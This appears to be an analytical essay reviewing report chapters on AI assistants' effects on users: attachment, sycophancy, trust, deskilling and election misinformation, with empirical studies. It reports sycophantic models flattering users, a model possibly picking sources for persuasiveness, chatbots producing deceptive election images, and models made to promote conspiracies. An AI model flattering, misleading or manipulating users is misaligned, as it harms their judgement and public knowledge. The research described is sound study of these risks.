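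| Care | Those with power attend to the needs of those who depend on them | Material dependence without a commitment to users' needs | A company withdraws an assistant that a visually impaired user needs to get around |

The comparison with human relationships has limits. In *The Code That Binds Us*, an expanded version of the chapter, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues point out that an assistant can simulate care but, assuming it has no experiences, cannot feel concern for anyone or be hurt by its user. Unlike a friend, an assistant that exploits someone does not risk that person's anger and loss of respect, so the responsibility for restraint falls on the developer.

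### Emotional and material dependence

Emotional dependence makes it hard for a user to bear parting with an assistant, but users can also depend on it materially, so that leaving it would cause practical difficulties. The visually impaired user in Chapter 11 has turned down a healthcare programme that helps people find their way around cities, because the assistant already does this. If the developer discontinues the assistant, the user will have lost both sources of help, even if they felt little affection for it.

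Replika, a companion app made by Luka, shows how emotional and material dependence can overlap. In early 2023 Luka removed some features and introduced safety measures, and companions that had been affectionate became cold and dismissive. Users described themselves as "heartbroken", and some felt as though a partner had undergone a lobotomy. Their reaction suggests emotional dependence, and Chapter 11 also discusses the case under material dependence because Luka had withdrawn a service that met a basic need for companionship.

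The distinction matters because the recommended duties differ. Developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence. Where people already rely on a product for something essential, developers should reduce the harm of withdrawing it. Replika's users were in both positions, and the duties conflicted. A less intimate companion might prevent new attachments, but making existing companions less intimate caused the distress. Chapter 10 recommends explaining such changes and involving users in them, which would probably have helped but would not have removed the conflict.

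### Trials of attachment

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether design itself causes attachment. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

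Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, their sense of being understood by 10 and their reliance by almost 3. Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap later narrowed to 4. Sadness at parting increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

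This strongly supports the report's prediction that relationship-seeking design creates attachment, but two details complicate the remedy. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so banning only extreme displays of affection would miss them. The topic also affected reliance more than the personality did, with emotional conversations raising it by almost 9 points compared with political ones. People could therefore still come to rely on a much colder assistant if they kept bringing it their troubles.

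An earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had more mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. At the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice were slightly less emotionally dependent than people using text, by 0.11 on a five-point scale. Chapter 10 would lead one to expect the opposite. But the expressive voice also increased daily use, from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16, and its advantages faded among heavier users.

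At the end of one trial, the participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a required minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier on average.

Products have moved away from the report's advice on human-like design. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from their unaltered model to the warmest version. The scores measure only how models talk, not whether companies have limited memory, as Chapter 9 suggested. Limiting memory might be less of a drawback than developers fear, since giving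 the model in the trial access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, though people who want an assistant to manage a calendar would presumably miss memory more.

### Agreement without friction

Chapter 11 uses Vallor's idea of a "frictionless" relationship, one without the resistance that other people put up. It quotes a Replika user on the appeal: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Sycophancy can produce such relationships even if nobody designs for them. Gabriel and colleagues worry that people who meet no disagreement have less reason to ask where they went wrong. They may also come to expect the same compliance from friends and family, or withdraw from them.

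Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes someone asking whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

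In one experiment, 800 people in the US discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model that endorsed their behaviour or a model that criticised it. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The experiment had no neutral model, so some of the difference may be due to the criticism. In a separate experiment, a warm, human-like tone did not significantly change the effect on people's judgement. This counts against Chapter 10's suggestion that human-like assistants would make flattery more convincing.

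The case of someone who wants to be flattered is less clear. Suppose a retired teacher, tired of decades of staff meetings, sets up a companion to take her side in everything. She knows what it is and finds it restful. Gabriel and colleagues say that people need not want to use an assistant for self-improvement, and her choice deserves respect under the report's conditions for consent. The argument from personal growth is therefore weak here. Making the companion challenge her for her own good would be the kind of paternalism the report warns against.

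Two reservations remain. The first is that she has to understand what she has chosen, and many people do not. Participants in the sycophancy experiments often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Manzini and colleagues add that human-like features can suggest that an assistant could have disagreed when it could not, which makes its agreement seem more valuable than it is. The second is that her choice affects other people. If she quarrels with her daughter and the companion assures her that she did nothing wrong, her daughter, who never agreed to the arrangement, may wait longer for an apology. These reservations justify making the setting explicit and keeping it off by default, but not refusing it to her.

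### Trust in competence and in alignment

Chapter 12 examines when users' trust in an assistant is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the assistant can do and whose interests the assistant serves. Users who trust a capable assistant too little miss useful help, and those who trust an assistant more than they should may disclose too much information or follow bad advice. The chapter distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment, and trust in the assistant from trust in its developer.

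| | Trust in the assistant | Trust in the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Belief that it can do the task. Misplaced if someone who knows little about finance hands over their money and cannot spot the errors | Belief that the company can do its part. Misplaced if it is unable to keep users' personal data safe |
| **Alignment** | Belief that it acts in the user's interests. Misplaced if a medical assistant has learned unsafe advice from an amateur forum | Belief that the company's aims fit the user's. Misplaced if it sells other firms privileged access to the user |

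The chapter gives the example of a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her. The assistant is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access to her. Its information may be accurate and her trips enjoyable, so each trip confirms her belief that it is competent, and no test of its accuracy would reveal the bias. To detect that bias, she would need to know how the developer makes money and what the system optimises for, which users can rarely find out.

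People can also mistake evidence of one kind of trustworthiness for evidence of another. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised people's trust in a model's ability by 6% to 8% and in its integrity by 6% to 9%, although agreeing with someone is not good evidence of either.

Some philosophers object that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Relying on something, they say, means predicting how it will behave, while trusting someone means expecting them to act from goodwill or honour a commitment. On this view, a kettle that breaks may disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. Gabriel and colleagues reply that they use the word "trust" more broadly. Users may experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know the assistant is a machine, and trust in an assistant can also come from trusting the people who built and tested it. They concede that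 the objection usefully draws attention to those people.

The first part of this reply explains why people speak of trusting assistants, but it doesn't show that the trust is ever warranted. The second part is better, although it makes trust in an assistant's alignment depend largely on trust in its developer. It is still useful to distinguish trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, because a well-meaning company can accidentally build an assistant that gives bad medical advice.

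### Over-reliance and loss of skill

People over-rely on an assistant when they depend on it more than its abilities or their own interests justify. They may lose skills as a result, as Chapter 9 warns. Chapter 12 mentions this only in a footnote, which adds that the loss may become a problem if a company discontinues the assistant.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse once the researchers took the assistant away. People asked more often when help was cheaper. Their later skill depended less on how often they asked than on how much of the reasoning they kept doing themselves. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more.

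The best-known workplace evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. After several clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why this finding is disputed. The study followed only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. Loss of skill is a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for attachment.

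### Proposed remedies

The most widely supported remedy is for an assistant to disclose that it is an AI. Chapter 10 cites research in which labelling health messages as AI-generated made people less willing to endorse them. In a later experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read advice attributed to either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery changed their judgement just as much. Disclosure also would not help the traveller, who already knows that a machine is booking her hotels but needs to know about the payments.

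Gabriel and colleagues also want developers to test for emotional dependence, and they suggest borrowing the professional norms of therapists, which combine friendliness with emotional distance. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that such tests are feasible but slow. Sadness at parting rose most in the fourth week, so a one-afternoon test would have missed that rise.

Chapter 10 suggests countering over-reliance with prompts that make people think first, such as a short delay before advice appears. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to an assistant when feedback encouraged them to reflect on how they used it. It also notes that assistants which guide users instead of answering directly have prevented losses in later performance, but have not yet left people better off than having no AI. Prompts that make people think first take time,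 which a student learning algebra may accept but someone booking a train probably won't. It would make sense to let users say which skills they want to keep.

Continuing consent is the hardest of the remedies to design. If an assistant asks for consent again after a month, the user's attachment to it may already influence the answer. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) identifies a related problem in conventional alignment research, which assumes that people's goals are stable and independent of the system that serves them. It proposes aligning AI to account for how user and system influence each other. One option for consent would be to ask users early what limits they want, such as on daily use or expressions of affection, and to require a waiting period before they can loosen them.

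## Misinformation and shared knowledge

In Chapter 16, Gabriel and colleagues consider what could happen to public knowledge when millions of people get facts from assistants they trust. They call any false information "misinformation", such as a wrong voter registration deadline given by a chatbot. They reserve "disinformation" for false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to cause harm, such as articles that a foreign agency writes under the name of an invented columnist.

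| Risk | Mechanism | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting users accept false answers | People readily believe sources they trust, and many don't know how a model produces its answers | One person's judgement |
| Assistants entrench existing views | Assistants learn to give answers that fit what the user already thinks | One person's judgement, then public debate |
| Public information becomes worse and more uniform | Cheap, plausible text crowds out reliable material, and many people rely on similar systems | Shared knowledge |
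| Propagandists run targeted campaigns | Assistants write, tailor and repeat messages, often in private conversations that outsiders cannot see | The targets' judgement and public opinion |

Public information can get worse even when nobody is manipulated. Suppose a few hundred people each ask an assistant to write a web page about the history of their town, find the draft plausible when they read it, and publish it. Some drafts give the wrong year for the closing of a mill, and other assistants later repeat that year because so many pages give it. The people who published the pages all acted on their own motives, and nothing bypassed their reasoning. A student who looks up the mill can reason as carefully as before, but she has less accurate information to reason from. She has lost no autonomy as Chapters 9 and 11 define it, yet she is less able to find out the truth by her own judgement.

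Gabriel and colleagues cite evidence that misinformation fuelled violence in India and discredited public health advice during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also cite scholars who think others have exaggerated its prevalence on social media, and they accept that research has not settled whether or how online misinformation shapes political beliefs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

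### False answers and the people who believe them

Misplaced trust does harm only if assistants give false answers and people believe them. There is much more evidence on whether assistants give false answers than on whether people believe them.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in mid-2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

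The 45% figure covers more than false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. In one answer, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and linked to a newspaper video that contained none of them. The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, and they had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the first and second rounds.

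De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) later asked six newer models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states. Their report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found that 29% of the answers in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% could have meaningfully misled a voter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The researchers chose the states partly because their voting rules were changing or in dispute, so accuracy across the whole country may well be higher.

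States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search results. Verifiable errors appeared in 7–8% of answers in autumn 2025 and in none in early 2026. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 89% of the time. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a harder test, in which the *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time.

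These results conflict less than they seem to, because assistants now do well on stable, widely published facts and worse on facts that are local or have just changed. The EBU journalists saw the same pattern in news. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Users are also less likely to notice a mistake about a county's new deadline for postal votes than one about the World Cup.

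The EBU cites a survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Few people deliberately ask AI about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, puts the figure at 8% of US adults. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a British survey in which 4.5% of people said they had used chatbots to help decide how to vote. Many more people see AI answers without asking for them, since 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results. The researchers in these studies graded answers and did not follow voters, so their results don't show how many people missed a deadline.

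### Entrenched views and corrected ones

Developers commonly train assistants to give answers that people rate highly. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree. Gabriel and colleagues worry that a user who distrusts postal voting, for instance, would then hear a one-sided account of it and become harder to correct. Over time, people with different assistants might no longer share enough facts to argue productively. Some might let an assistant decide who they vote for, and take less part in politics.

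The experiments on personal quarrels in the previous section support part of this, because flattering models made people surer that they were right. Chatbots have done much better on political falsehoods. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden described a study by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. He and his colleagues posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about elections and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but many praised the user's patriotism while doing so, which suggests that a model can be sycophantic in tone without agreeing to false claims.

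Other tests had similar results. When de la Fuente and colleagues put leading questions to their six models, no model affirmed the false claim more than 4% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Chatbots are less reliable on details. Half of the responses in the Brennan Center study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, which gives a suspicious user a reason to dismiss the rest.

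None of this quite tests the chapter's prediction, which concerns assistants that have learned a user's politics over months. States United tried to approximate this with a Google account that had a history of browsing election-sceptical sites, but Google answered all 79 queries with only lists of links. MIT researchers have started to compare the answers that different voters receive. According to Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, they think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

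The best evidence against the prediction is a 2024 experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Esther Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the result does not seem to depend on special trust in AI.

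The model in the 2024 experiment corrected people's beliefs with arguments tailored closely to each person. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. Whether an assistant corrects or strengthens false beliefs therefore depends a great deal on its instructions, which its developer largely controls.

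Assistants do not have to make people less interested in politics either. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Those who used an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. However, intentions are weaker evidence than votes, and the researchers designed this guide to inform voters, whereas general chatbots are not designed for that purpose.

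### Worse and more uniform public information

The *Washington Post* test is a small but clear example of the loop in the story about the mill. According to Wilkins, the false voting information in the chatbots' guides usually came from other AI-generated websites.

AI summaries can also harm accurate news sources. In the research the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, so a newspaper could lose trust over a story it reported correctly. Even when the summary is good, satisfied readers may never visit the newspaper. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people followed fewer links when an AI summary appeared in their search results. The *Financial Times* has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search. If such losses mean fewer reporters, assistants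 and everyone else will have less reporting to summarise.

Shared knowledge also decays for reasons other than AI. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in the chatbots' answers led to US government pages on election security, many of which the administration had taken down.

Gabriel and colleagues also expect people who rely on assistants to encounter a narrower range of ideas. Experiments on writing give this some support. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers found the resulting stories better written and more enjoyable, but the stories were more alike than those written without the model's ideas. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety appeared only across the whole collection.

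Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found a more troubling version in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They had 118 people in India and the US write on cultural topics, with or without AI suggestions, and the suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Both experiments used short tasks and measured only writing, so they don't show whether people's opinions converge too.

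### Influence operations and fake images

Chapter 16 describes several ways propagandists might use assistants. In the most alarming, a hostile group compromises an assistant, which then nudges a voter towards a view through months of friendly conversation. Repetition makes false claims more believable, and nobody but the voter would see the messages.

The operations that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 look more ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. The operators also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins and to polish their internal work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just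 Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets.

In all three cases the propagandists used the assistant for writing or clerical work, not against its own user. The Iranian stories could damage shared knowledge even if they changed few votes, because readers of a local paper need to know that its reporters are real. OpenAI can describe only the operations it caught, so more private kinds of influence could be going undetected. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little to political persuasion, which is a reason to worry more about mass-produced messages than about precisely targeted ones.

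Fake images are also easy to produce. Norden's team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for images that would support false claims about elections. Most refused, but xAI's Grok complied. Every image tool the team then tried produced at least some deceptive material. One version of ChatGPT declined to forge a document from a federal agency, then offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster version of ChatGPT removed the joke version's warning label and used the real department's name.

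### What the remedies can do

Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to cite sources for factual claims. Citations help only if the sources support the claims and people check them, and the EBU and Lieb give reasons to doubt both. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between the sources a model cited and its accuracy. A harder problem, raised in a footnote in Chapter 16, is that an advanced model might choose sources because it expects people to find them persuasive. More citations would then make its answers more convincing without making them more reliable. For questions about voting, a link to the office that sets the rules is more useful than a long list of sources. In the States United test, ChatGPT mentioned an official state site in 88% of its answers about polling places but in only 34% of its other answers.

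Less personalisation might stop assistants from telling people what their side already believes. But the conspiracy experiments worked by addressing each person's own reasons, and giving everyone the same answer would add to the uniformity the chapter also warns about. A better rule would let an assistant adapt its explanation to what the user asks and knows, but keep its account of the facts the same for everyone.

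Prompts for critical thinking, such as a suggestion to look at a second source, raise the problem of manipulation again. Gabriel and colleagues say such prompts must be transparent to avoid undermining users' autonomy. Suppose an assistant suggests a second source whenever someone reads criticism of the mayor, but never when they read praise. The pattern would be propaganda even though each suggestion is sensible. To detect it, users or an independent auditor would have to know what triggers the prompts, not just that the prompts exist.

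Developers could also keep assistants from expressing political opinions or working for campaigns. Gabriel and colleagues concede that filters can fail, that violations are hard to attribute, and that critics think similar bans on political advertising favour incumbents. Restrictions can deprive voters of useful help. In February 2026, Google began replacing many of its written answers about elections with lists of links. The written answers had mentioned an official state site 56% of the time, while the lists had no text recommending one.

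Labelling works better for images than for text. According to the chapter, an early OpenAI detector recognised only 26% of AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A California law in force since August 2026 requires companies to mark AI-generated images in their metadata, but it does not require one company's tools to read another's marks. OpenAI also embeds an invisible watermark that can survive screenshots, though it acknowledges in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that such tools are not a complete solution. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-generated images, even their own. Propagandists can also use open models, which developers have little control over after release.

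Gabriel and colleagues recommend that public education teach people how to check claims as well as warn them that AI can deceive. Warnings alone can help liars, because widespread suspicion of deepfakes makes it more plausible for a politician caught on a genuine recording to call it a fake. This advantage is known as the "liar's dividend".

Education and citations can help readers judge an article, but they don't fund journalism, so Chapter 16 has little to offer a newspaper that loses readers to accurate summaries. The EBU wants more control for publishers over how assistants use their work and prominent links back to the original. According to the EBU (2025) announcement of its study, the organization is also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism.
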